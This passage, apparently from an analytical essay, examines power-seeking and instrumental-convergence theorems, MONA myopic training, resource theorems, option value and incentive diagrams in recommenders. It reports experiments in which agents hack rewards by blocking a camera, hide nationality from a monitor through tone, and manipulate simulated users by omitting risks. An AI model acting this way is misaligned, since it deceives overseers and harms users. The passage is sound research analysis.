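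Lowering the discount rate therefore changes which rewards lead to each optimal policy, but it doesn't rule out any of those policies. If the original rewards are uniform and γ = 0.9, then 65% of goals favour opening, and the figure is still 65% after every one of them is rewritten for γ* = 0.1. The rewritten rewards are no longer independent, since the hall's reward depends on those of the rooms behind it, and this dependence makes the short-sighted agent act as if it were farsighted. Rewriting the rewards also requires computing the optimal values first, which means solving the long-run problem that the short-sighted agent was supposed to avoid. A designer is unlikely to do this by accident with a formula. But people do reward forecast long-run value, as when a manager rewards an employee today for work that should bring benefits in three years, and an agent trained on such rewards can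 act like a farsighted one if the forecasts are good.

### Short optimisation with a long forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this combination into a training method in *MONA* (2025), which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise only the immediate reward for its current action plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer may be a person, another model or a hand-written rule, but it must not base the estimate on what the action led to.

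MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps together. Opening the door to a poor hall has the same structure, since the move raises the agent's reward only through what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what and which quantities the agent is trained to raise, to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval of the current step, though this still gives it a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

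They also prove a counterpart of Proposition E.30. If the approval score equals the expected optimal value of the next state, the MONA agent's policy is optimal for the whole original task. In the door example, an agent trained this way would open the door for the same goals as a farsighted agent. A short horizon therefore gives no protection by itself, because the overseer does the long-range planning instead, and the agent keeps its options open wherever the overseer's forecasts favour doing so.

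The experiments compare ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA on the same rewards. The task most similar to the door example is a small grid world with two blocks and a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Each block in the hole earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The intended behaviour is to push in one block, which ends the episode. But an agent that first uses a block to obstruct the camera's view can push in both blocks and earn the block reward twice. Obstructing the camera earns nothing itself and takes extra steps, so it is worthwhile only because it lets the episode continue.

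Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy exactly for increasingly long optimisation horizons. The approval score came from the value function of a policy that behaves as intended. At a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single block, and at longer horizons it obstructed the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but even with heavy noise they could find a horizon at which it did well without obstructing the camera. The result depends on the choice of forecast, because approval based on the best achievable score would have rewarded obstructing the camera, by the theorem above.

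The other two tasks use a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and have two steps each. In one, the model writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover, and this score has a tenth of the weight of the code's score. Over ten training runs with different random seeds, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote very simple tests that almost any code would pass. Their measured reward was high, but their code scored low on separate, high-quality tests. Models trained with MONA got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

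In the remaining task, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision matches the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality, and both methods kept the penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Over five runs, the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while the MONA agent scored about as high as is possible without it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

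Replacing the forecast with a measured outcome undid the effect. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each episode and used the resulting reward as the approval score. The agent was still trained on one step at a time, but it learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary because the frozen model responded to the tone. This illustrates Proposition E.30 in practice. The discount rate was as low as before, but the approval score now reflected the action's real long-run value, including the part that the designers did not want.

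The two methods received identical rewards in the main comparisons, so these results are good evidence that lengthening the horizon creates the incentive when a first step can prepare a second. They are weaker evidence about how large the effect would be elsewhere, because the researchers designed all three tasks to reward a two-stage strategy. In the programming task, they also prompted the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve.

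MONA can also keep a system from learning good actions whose value its overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this drawback with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer forecasting the move's value would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

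Looking one step further ahead can move an agent away from the long-run optimum. Farquhar and colleagues give a small deterministic example in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91, the best possible, while one that looks two steps ahead takes the other branch and gets −91. Similarly, with the skewed rewards in the door example, a moderately patient agent closed the door more often than a myopic one.

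Training may also fail to find a strategy that the longer horizon makes worthwhile. In another experiment, which the researchers left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each was certain to value the prize more highly in half of them. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could have taken turns winning at a very low price. They tried this during training and earned more, but they went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training two agents at once over long episodes.

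## Reversible and irreversible moves: three rooms, a dam and a stock of resources

Both moves at the door were final, since an agent that closed it stayed outside and an agent that opened it ended in a room with no exit. We therefore can't use this example to separate the effect of the number of outcomes behind a move from the effect of being unable to go back. To separate them, we can start with an environment where the agent can undo every move and then remove one exit.

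### Three rooms

Suppose a robot can stay in its current room or move to either of the other two at each step, and call the rooms L, C and R. Rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. From the next step on, the robot can be in whichever room has the highest reward, so its POWER is the mean of the best of three draws, 3/4, in every room and at every discount rate. This is the ceiling on POWER mentioned earlier, which Turner and colleagues state as Proposition 5.4. No policy can collect more on any step than the reward of the best state, so POWER, an average reward per step, can't exceed the mean of that reward.

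If the exits from L are bricked up but the ways in stay open, L becomes a terminal state and its POWER falls to 1/2. C and R keep their POWER of 3/4, because a robot in either room can still go to the best of the three rooms and stay there. Moving from C to L now lowers the robot's POWER by 1/4, whereas before it left it unchanged.

Suppose an average-optimal robot is in room C. Turner and colleagues consider only stationary policies, which take the same action every time the agent is in the same state. They require an average-optimal policy to achieve the highest long-run average reward from every state. Whether such a policy can send the robot from C to L depends on which room has the highest reward.

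| Best room | L has exits | L has no exits |
|---|---|---|
| L | yes | yes |
| R | yes | no |
| C | no | no |

If R is best and L has exits, the robot can pass through L on its way there, because one step of lower reward doesn't affect a long-run average. If C is best, a stationary policy that leaves C once will leave it on every visit, so the robot never settles there. Each room is best for a third of reward functions. An average-optimal policy can therefore start by going to L for 2/3 of reward functions when L has exits and for 1/3 when it has none.

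The robot ends up in L for 1/3 of reward functions in both versions. Corollary 6.14 of the 2021 paper likewise concerns where an agent stays, not which states it passes through. It shows that average-optimal policies tend not to stay in any given 1-cycle if the agent could stay somewhere else instead. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle at the centre of a room. For most reward functions it will not idle at that particular spot, but it may well cross it. Entering a state without exits means staying there, so a tendency not to end up in such a state is also a tendency not to enter it. Their conclusion about shutdown relies on this step, since the usual model of shutdown is a terminal state.

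The 2/3 figure holds only for stationary policies. A robot that could remember its past moves could visit L once, return to C and stay there, with no loss of average reward. Going to L first would then be optimal for every reward function, and removing the exits would cut the share from 1 to 1/3.

Discounting has the opposite effect. At any γ below 1, a detour lowers the robot's return, and since every room is one step away, the robot goes straight to the best one. It goes to L for 1/3 of reward functions, whether or not L has exits. For a discounting agent, exits from a room matter only if the room lies on the way to somewhere else.

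### Rooms in a line

Suppose that the rooms stand in a line, with C in the middle, and that the robot can move only to a neighbouring room or stay. A robot in C still has POWER of 3/4. A robot in L has three plans worth considering: stay in L, go to C and stay there, or go through C to R. If *l*, *c* and *r* are the rewards,

POWER(L, γ) = E[max(*l*, *c*, (1 − γ)*c* + γ*r*)]

Write T for the better of the last two terms. Because *l* is uniform, the mean of max(*l*, T) is (1 + E[T²])/2, and E[T²] works out at 1/3 + γ/12 + γ²/12. This gives

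POWER(L, γ) = 3/4 − (1 − γ)(2 + γ)/24

| γ | POWER in an end room | Gap to the middle room | Largest gap that Proposition 5.5 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.698 | 0.052 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.738 | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.749 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 |

The end room is worse only because the far room takes longer to reach, and this matters less as the robot becomes more patient. Proposition 5.5 generalizes this. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between *b* and *c*, then their POWER differs by at most (*c* − *b*)(1 − γ).

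The proof compares the weaker state with a detour through the stronger one. An agent in the weaker state can move to the stronger one and then do whatever an agent there would do. At worst it collects *b* for one step, so

POWER(weaker) ≥ (1 − γ)*b* + γ × POWER(stronger)

Rearranged, this makes the gap at most (1 − γ) × (POWER(stronger) − *b*), and POWER can't exceed *c*. The bound is loose for the rooms because it assumes the worst possible reward on the way. The average reward on the way is 1/2, and using that instead of *b* in the same argument gives a bound of (1 − γ)/4, or 0.025 at γ = 0.9.

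If two states are *k* steps apart in each direction, the same argument shows that their POWER differs by at most (*c* − *b*)(1 − γ^*k*). For rewards between 0 and 1 and *k* = 100, this bound is 0.63 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 1 it is zero for every *k*, so states that an agent can travel between with certainty have equal POWER. They also have the same recurrent state distributions, because a journey of finite length does not affect a long-run average.

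At γ = 1, the inequality means that a state has at least as much POWER as any state the agent can reach from it. When transitions are random, the same bound holds for the expected POWER after any action, so no action raises expected POWER. One action therefore seeks more POWER than another only in the sense that it loses less. If every move is reversible, no action loses POWER, so all actions tie.

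Optimal policies do not always preserve the present state, even when leaving it is irreversible and reduces POWER. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that moves through a room containing a vase, and suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase immediately, since this strictly reduces the available options. If the three-room robot has a vase that it can break but not mend, there are six states, one for each room with the vase intact and one for each with it broken. At γ = 1, POWER is 6/7 before the vase is broken and 3/4 afterwards. Leaving the vase alone for now can begin an average-optimal policy for every reward function, while breaking it now can do so for only half of them. But for that half, the best of the six states has a broken vase, so an average-optimal robot must eventually break it.

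### A dam and a valley

Decades earlier, economists had studied what a decision-maker loses by making an irreversible move before it knows what it will want. Suppose a government can dam a valley. The dam yields 1 now and 6 later. The intact valley yields nothing now and will later be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The government can decide now or wait until it knows which.

If the government builds the dam now, it gets 1 + 6 = 7. If it waits, it gives up the 1, but it can then build if the valley proves worthless, which gives 6, and otherwise keep the valley, which gives 10. Waiting gives 8 on average, so it is better than building now, even though the dam's later payoff of 6 is higher than the valley's expected worth of 5. If the government could demolish the dam and restore the valley for free, building now would give 1 + 8 = 9, and it would have no reason to wait.

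The cost of restoring the valley can also lie between these extremes. If it is 2, building now gives 1 + (6 + 8)/2 = 8, the same as waiting. If it is lower, the government should build now. If it is 4 or more, the government would never restore the valley, so the dam is effectively permanent.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea behind this calculation, and the economist Claude Henry published a related analysis in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in two periods. It compares a planner who will learn the later benefits before the second decision with one who replaces them by their expected value. For a planner who does not build in the first period, the difference is

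E[max(benefit of keeping, benefit of building)] − max(E[benefit of keeping], E[benefit of building])

This quantity is the quasi-option value. For the dam it is 8 − 6 = 2. It can never be negative, because the mean of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the means, and it does not depend on risk aversion. An analyst who replaced the uncertain benefits with their expected values would compare 7 with 6 and build. Fisher admits that this practice may seem irrational, and that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have followed it. The quasi-option value is also the first-period benefit that the dam would have to exceed to be worth building at once.

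Fisher argues that the quasi-option value is formally equivalent to the value, in investment theory, of a firm's option to postpone a project. The two differ in the dam example. A government that can wait gets 8, while one that must decide now on expected values builds and gets 7, so the option to postpone is worth 1. The quasi-option value is 2 because it compares two ways of not building. The two values are equal when not building is the better choice in both calculations.

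According to the OECD, a quasi-option value arises only when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more occur together. If the government never finds out what the valley is worth, waiting gives 6 and building gives 7, and free restoration would add nothing. How the government learns also matters. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which news about the consequences arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. If the government could learn the valley's worth only by building, waiting would again give 6, and there would be no case for waiting.

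### An agent that already knows what it wants

Each agent in the theorems of Turner and colleagues has a fixed reward function and plans with full knowledge of it, so it learns nothing about its goal. Only the observer who draws reward functions from a distribution, or counts their rearrangements, is uncertain. Turner and colleagues add that their theorems don't depend on the observer's uncertainty, because the results also apply to a single known reward function and its rearrangements.

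If the government has the same knowledge, it knows from the start whether the valley is worth 0 or 10. When the dam is permanent, the government builds at once if the valley is worthless, getting 7, and never builds if the valley is worth 10, so the average is 8.5. When restoration is free, it builds at once in both cases, because it can collect the 1 and then restore a valuable valley, and the average rises to 9.

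| | Permanent dam | Free restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Will learn, builds now | 7 | 9 |
| Will learn, waits | 8 | 8 |
| Knows from the start | 8.5 | 9 |

If the dam is permanent, the informed government builds it for half of its possible goals instead of all of them, just as removing the exits from L cut the share of goals that allow the robot to enter. But no informed government gives up anything to keep its options open. When the valley is worthless, it builds the dam even though this closes off an option for ever. By contrast, the government that expects to learn gives up 1 to keep a choice that it may not use.

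The same difference explains why POWER and optimality probability can disagree. POWER resembles the first term of the quasi-option value, a mean of a maximum. It is the average reward per step of an agent that learns its reward function on arriving at a state, before it makes its next move. In the garden and hall example from the first section, an average-optimal agent that already knew its rewards had to go northeast for 2/3 of reward functions. An agent that would learn them only after its first move should go north, because it expects 3/4 there and 2/3 to the northeast. POWER describes what a position is worth to an agent that is still unsure of its goal, but the theorems about optimal actions apply it to agents that already know theirs.

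### Regions and resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to prove Omohundro's claim that advanced systems would gather resources. They start from what resources allow an agent to do, rather than from options.

Their universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The actions available in a region depend on the resources it allocates there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and the agent can use what it gains at one step in later steps. The agent has a utility function for each region, and its total utility is the sum of these, evaluated only at the universe's final state. It adopts the best plan that its resources permit.

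Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an agent indifferent to a region if its utility is the same whatever state the region is in. A null action produces no new resources. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that always returns the resources put in and at least once yields something new. Their example is building solar panels, which uses energy that the panels later return. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources.

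By their first theorem, if a cheap lunch uses only resources that an optimal plan leaves spare, and the agent is indifferent to the region, then some optimal plan takes a non-null action there. The agent loses nothing by collecting the extra resources, but it may have no use for them.

Their second theorem gives conditions under which it must collect them. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. If the agent is indifferent to the region, then every optimal plan takes a non-null action there, provided that:

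- the region offers a cheap lunch that is compatible with some plan for the other regions;
- the cheap lunch supplies the resources which that plan needs;
- that plan achieves more than *u*.

In the proof, any plan with only null actions in the region gets at most *u* from the other regions, and another available plan gets more. A third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. If its utility there varies by at most Δ, the conclusion still holds as long as some available plan gets more than *u* + Δ from the other regions.

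These theorems give conditions for one utility function at a time, whereas Turner and colleagues fix the environment and ask how many reward functions favour an action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but they use "most" informally, and the claim depends on how many goals further resources would help. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can already achieve everything it wants with what it has, because that agent fails the third condition.

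*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes how particular the model's rules are, with discrete regions and a fixed way of turning one step's resources into the next step's. The paper also proves that neither power nor any other convergent instrumental goal can rank all the options an agent might face. The regional model has a similar gap, because its theorems cover outright gains but don't settle which exchanges an agent should make. For example, an agent that gives up iron to get timber takes a non-null action, but it has not had a cheap lunch, because it no longer has the iron.

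### Burning bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their results with a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the bit into X and gives the agent one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

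There are two regions of four bits each. The home region starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1. The other region, *h*, starts as 1111, and each 1 there is worth *w*. If the agent uses only its home region, the best it can do is burn two bits and use the energy to set the other two to 1, so *u* = 2. If it burns all four bits of *h*, it can set all four home bits to 1 and get 4. An agent with *w* = 0 therefore burns all of *h*.

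If the agent values *h*, its utility there can vary by 4*w*, and the condition of the third theorem is 4 > 2 + 4*w*, or *w* < 1/2. In this example, 1/2 is the exact threshold. Each pair of bits burned in *h* yields one more 1 at home but lowers the agent's utility in *h* by 2*w*, so the agent strips *h* if *w* is below 1/2 and leaves it untouched if *w* is above.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could make *w* large. He also finds the case of the indifferent agent plausible but not novel, since nobody expected an agent that cares nothing for people to treat them well. A large weight does protect a region that starts as 1111. But suppose the inhabitants of *h* like it as 0101. An agent that gives *h* a low weight burns it, and one that gives it a high weight turns the 0s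 into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in a region with positive weight, so no choice of *w* preserves the pattern. A large weight protects the region only if the agent values the same states as the inhabitants do, and the theorems don't address whether designers can ensure that.

The theorems guarantee less than the Bit Universe suggests. A non-null action is any action that yields something new, so picking up fallen branches in a forest counts as one just as cutting down the trees does. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes between pursuing a goal at all and pursuing it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The second theorem establishes only the former. In the Bit Universe, the agent strips the region completely because every bit there is useful and the agent loses nothing it values by burning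 it.

### Whether the resource theorems need one-way moves

None of the three theorems requires an irreversible transition. Suppose the agent needs a key that lies in region *h*, and it can borrow the key, use it elsewhere and put it back. Its utility is higher with the key than without, so every optimal plan takes it. Nothing is used up and no option closes. The theorem requires only a useful resource and at least two steps, because the agent can't use a resource in the same step in which it acquires it.

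Much of what happens to the bits still depends on one-way moves. Suppose that only the bits in *h* recover one step after the agent burns them. The second theorem still applies when *w* = 0, and every optimal plan still burns bits in *h*, but the inhabitants get their region back. If the bits at home also recover, the agent can produce all the energy it needs there, *u* rises from 2 to 4, and the third condition fails. In this example, the agent has to go elsewhere for energy because its own supply runs out permanently.

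Self-preservation does need a transition that closes off options. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the agent's death only by adding a rule that, once certain regions enter certain states, none of the agent's later actions have any effect. They describe such additions as somewhat ad hoc, because their model places the agent outside the universe it acts on. Their theorems are about acquiring resources, and an argument for avoiding shutdown would have to start from the added rule.

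A resource theorem and a POWER theorem can also give different accounts of the same behaviour. Suppose an MDP's state includes the agent's stock of resources, and at each step the agent can add or spend one unit and can always reverse either move. The agent can then reach any level of stock from any other with certainty, so by the argument for the three rooms all levels, including an empty store, have equal POWER at γ = 1. At lower γ a full store may have more POWER, but only because filling an empty one takes time. The agent may still have to gather resources to reach its best outcome, and in the regional model this would be a necessary non-null action, although gathering doesn't raise the agent's POWER at γ = 1.

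In the discussion section of the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to conjecture that most goals would lead a very farsighted optimal agent to gain power by gathering resources, leaving other agents worse off. In the limit of γ = 1, however, no action raises expected POWER. Gathering resources can then seek more POWER than not gathering them only if an agent that waits would permanently lose the chance, for example because a rival takes them first or the supply runs out.

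## A recommender whose next user depends on its last answer

Researchers often model recommendation as a contextual bandit, although the item shown may affect which user comes next or that user's mood. This influence alone doesn't give the system an option it needs to protect, because it may be able to undo everything it does.

Suppose a news app can show each user either a useful article or bait, meaning a headline that promises more than the article delivers. Bait gives an immediate reward of 1 but leaves the next user annoyed. A useful article gives an immediate reward of 0 but leaves the next user satisfied. The app also gets a bonus of 2 for each satisfied user, whatever it shows them, and no bonus for annoyed users.

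| | Show bait | Serve a useful article |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyed user | 1 | 0 |
| Content user | 3 | 2 |

A myopic app baits every user, since baiting gives 1 more reward in both rows. Serving adds 2 to the reward on the next step, which is worth 2γ now, and the choice has no effect after that. Serving is therefore better when γ exceeds 1/2. In the long run, an app that always serves averages a reward of 2 per step, and one that always baits averages 1.

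A farsighted app's reason to steer its users' mood depends on the bonuses. If annoyed users bring the bonus of 2, perhaps because they stay to argue in the comments, baiting is better at every discount rate. The app can move from either kind of user to the other in one step, so the two states have equal POWER.

More generally, serving is better when γ times the extra bonus from a content user exceeds the extra payment for bait. Swapping the two bonuses and the two payments changes the sign of both sides, which reverses the inequality. So every reward function of this form that favours serving has a counterpart that favours baiting.

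The even split assumes that bait adds the same reward with both kinds of user. If each of the four cells in the table instead has its own independent uniform reward, an average-optimal app can settle into serving content users, baiting annoyed ones, or alternating between the two moods. Alternating gives the average of two draws and is best with probability 7/24, while each of the other patterns is best with probability 17/48. An app with a content user therefore baits for 31/48 of reward functions, about 65%, and one with an annoyed user serves for the same share. Under most reward functions, the app changes the current mood, much as a robot under most reward functions doesn't settle at one particular spot, but neither mood is favoured over the other.

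### The path from decision to reward

The proof about MONA's incentives applies a test from *Agent Incentives* by Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021). The test requires only a causal influence diagram, in which one node represents the agent's decision, some represent utilities (the quantities the agent maximises), and the rest describe the environment. An arrow means that one node directly affects another.

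They define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X by asking what would happen if X alone responded to a different decision. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some decision *d* gives

E[U with X as it would be after *d*] ≠ E[U]

where U is total utility and both expectations are conditional on what the agent has observed. At γ = 0.9, the news app serves, and the next user's bonus is worth 1.8. If the app served but the next user were annoyed anyway, as after bait, it would lose the 1.8. The app therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the next user's mood.

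Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect utility, so changing how X responds makes no difference. They also show that any diagram with such a path has some set of numerical relationships for which the incentive exists.

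In the news app, X is the next context. The path needs an arrow from the decision to X and another from X to a reward that the agent maximises.

| Task | Answer affects next context | Next reward counts | Path through next context |
|---|---|---|---|
| True bandit, γ = 0 | no | no | no |
| True bandit, γ = 0.9 | no | yes | no |
| News app, γ = 0 | yes | no | no |
| News app, γ = 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |

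In a true bandit, the agent's answer doesn't affect the next context, so no choice of rewards or discount rate can give the agent an incentive to control later contexts. This remains true if we treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, because the policy affects every later answer and its reward but not the later contexts.

The criterion is weaker than a theorem about most reward functions. If both moods bring the same bonus, the path remains but the incentive disappears, which is why Everitt and colleagues speak of a diagram "admitting" an incentive. The criterion also doesn't give the incentive's direction, since the app has an incentive to control the mood whichever mood brings the larger bonus. Everitt and colleagues add that their results can't compare the strength of incentives and that the analyst has to know the causal relationships. Finally, the criterion concerns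 what an optimal policy could gain from control. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) treats the agent's intentions, the reasons it chose its policy, as a separate question, though one with the same graphical criteria.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to control opinions. They suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from influenced opinions to reward, provided the model predicts the original user's clicks without reflecting the effect of earlier posts.

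Even in a true bandit, an action can affect its reward through something that happens within the round, such as the user's immediate reaction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, in conversations that sometimes lasted one turn. In simulated therapy, where users said they wanted to do something harmful and rewarded agreement, the model learned within a few training iterations to encourage them. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, it learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with the rest.

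In a two-turn task, the model advised users who were unsure about a harmful step such as trying drugs. Users who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks. Here the reward does depend on the user's later state, though Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic.

### A myopic learner that cooperates with its future self

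In the diagram, a news app trained at γ = 0 has no incentive to control the next user's mood. Whether training at γ = 0 produces a myopic policy is a separate question, which *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. The paper calls an incentive hidden if a learner with enough capacity and training still does not act on it more often than chance.

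Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. The rewards are those in the news app's table, halved and then reduced by 1, with defecting in place of baiting and cooperating in place of serving. Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. The agent doesn't observe its previous move, and its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. It learns with γ = 0, so it passes the test if it defects.

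In a companion test, the learner has to predict two random numbers with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other loses all its variance on the next step, making it easy to predict. A learner fails if it accepts a larger error now for a smaller one later.

Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the inner learner's discount rate stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed. Larger populations and shorter intervals both raised the failure rate.

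A longer horizon can't be the whole explanation for the cooperation. An outer loop that selects on performance over several steps can favour cooperating because it counts the later benefit, but with population-based training, learners cooperated even when the interval was one step. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

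The other mechanism is a correlation between the agent's present move and its previous one. An agent that mostly cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it tends to collect the bonus while cooperating, and a rule that compares average scores credits the bonus to the present move. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, with γ = 0 and no outer loop. The agent chose the action with the higher estimate, except that it explored at random 10% of the time. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating would earn −1/2. But in a run of defections, most moves follow a defection and score −1/2, while in a run of cooperation most moves score 0.

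In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent failed by learning to cooperate most of the time, with both estimates near −0.07. In the other runs it always defected. The failures persisted in experiments of 50,000 steps, but they depended on starting the agent with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and an initial state of cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect. The result shows that such failures can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often they would occur in practice.

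The causal criterion still holds here, because it describes what an optimal policy gains under a stated objective. The outer loop has its own objective, which can include later rewards, and the correlation effect comes from an error in estimating the myopic objective. An analyst who drew the diagram from the inner learner's discount rate alone would miss both effects. The theorem behind MONA has the same limit. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes the incentive reinforcement learning gives for multi-step strategies, but doesn't guarantee that the policy never pursues one.

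### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. When a learner cooperates, the bonus goes to whichever learner comes next, which lowers the cooperating learner's relative score. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary learners, and it prevented every failure in Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

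It did not work in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of news recommendation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to a user makes that type of user more interested in similar articles, and types that like what they see become more likely to return. The researchers trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks, with and without an outer loop that selected the most accurate every ten steps.

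The outer loop made the recommenders more accurate, and both the mix of users and their interests changed faster. Some of this drift is built into the simulation, so recommenders should be compared at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, there was less drift with the outer loop than with ordinary training, and above 60% there was more. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive.

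After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted almost entirely of one type of user. Every type keeps some probability of appearing, so the recommender never formally closes off an audience. But a type's loyalty changes only when one of its members appears, so a type that has nearly vanished is unlikely to recover. A model with reversible moves can therefore behave almost like an irreversible one.

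Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran this simulation and explained why context swapping failed. Each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, so swapping only weakens the incentive. Swapping slowed learning and drift at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate. Accurate recommenders show users the same topics more often, so the final drift was larger.

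Their alternative cuts the path in the diagram by scoring each recommender as if users' interests had developed without its influence, for example by holding those interests at their starting values. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy. It didn't stop the drift, because users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Removing an agent's incentive to steer a state therefore doesn't stop its ordinary behaviour from changing that state.

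### Recommenders built to count later reward

More recent work on recommenders deliberately gives more weight to later reward. *RecoMind* (2025) addresses the problem that systems trained for immediate engagement can become repetitive. It retrains them with reinforcement learning on whole sessions, using the existing models to simulate users. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest rewards its recommenders for deeper sessions and for interests that are new to the user. Engagement and retention rose in online experiments, and Pinterest now uses the method in several parts of its service. Both methods add the arrow from a user's later state to the objective, which completes the path.

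Actions can also shape later contexts through the system's own data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in some category. It rarely shows the category, so it gets little evidence to correct the estimate. A temporary campaign that promotes the category can change the feed even after the campaign ends, because the system has learned from the user's responses.

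*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies population-based training to language models, adjusting settings such as the learning rate during reinforcement learning. The best model's lineage moves repeatedly between quite different training regimes. By the argument above, such training could reveal a hidden incentive only if a model's answers affected which problems or users it got later. If the developers choose training problems independently of earlier answers, the outer loop has no such effect to select for.

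All the calculations for the news app treat the reward function as fixed while the user's mood changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) instead studies MDPs in which the system can change the reward function itself, as when a recommender changes what its users like. The designer then also has to decide whether the user's earlier or later preferences should count. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for this setting and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

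## Pac-Man and the ghost: the theorems of 2021

For the news app, every reward function that favoured serving had a counterpart that favoured baiting, because the two moods were interchangeable. Swapping rewards in the same way gives a lopsided result when one action leads to a copy of everything another action offers, plus something more. Turner and colleagues built their 2021 theorems on this observation.

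### Two rooms and an off switch

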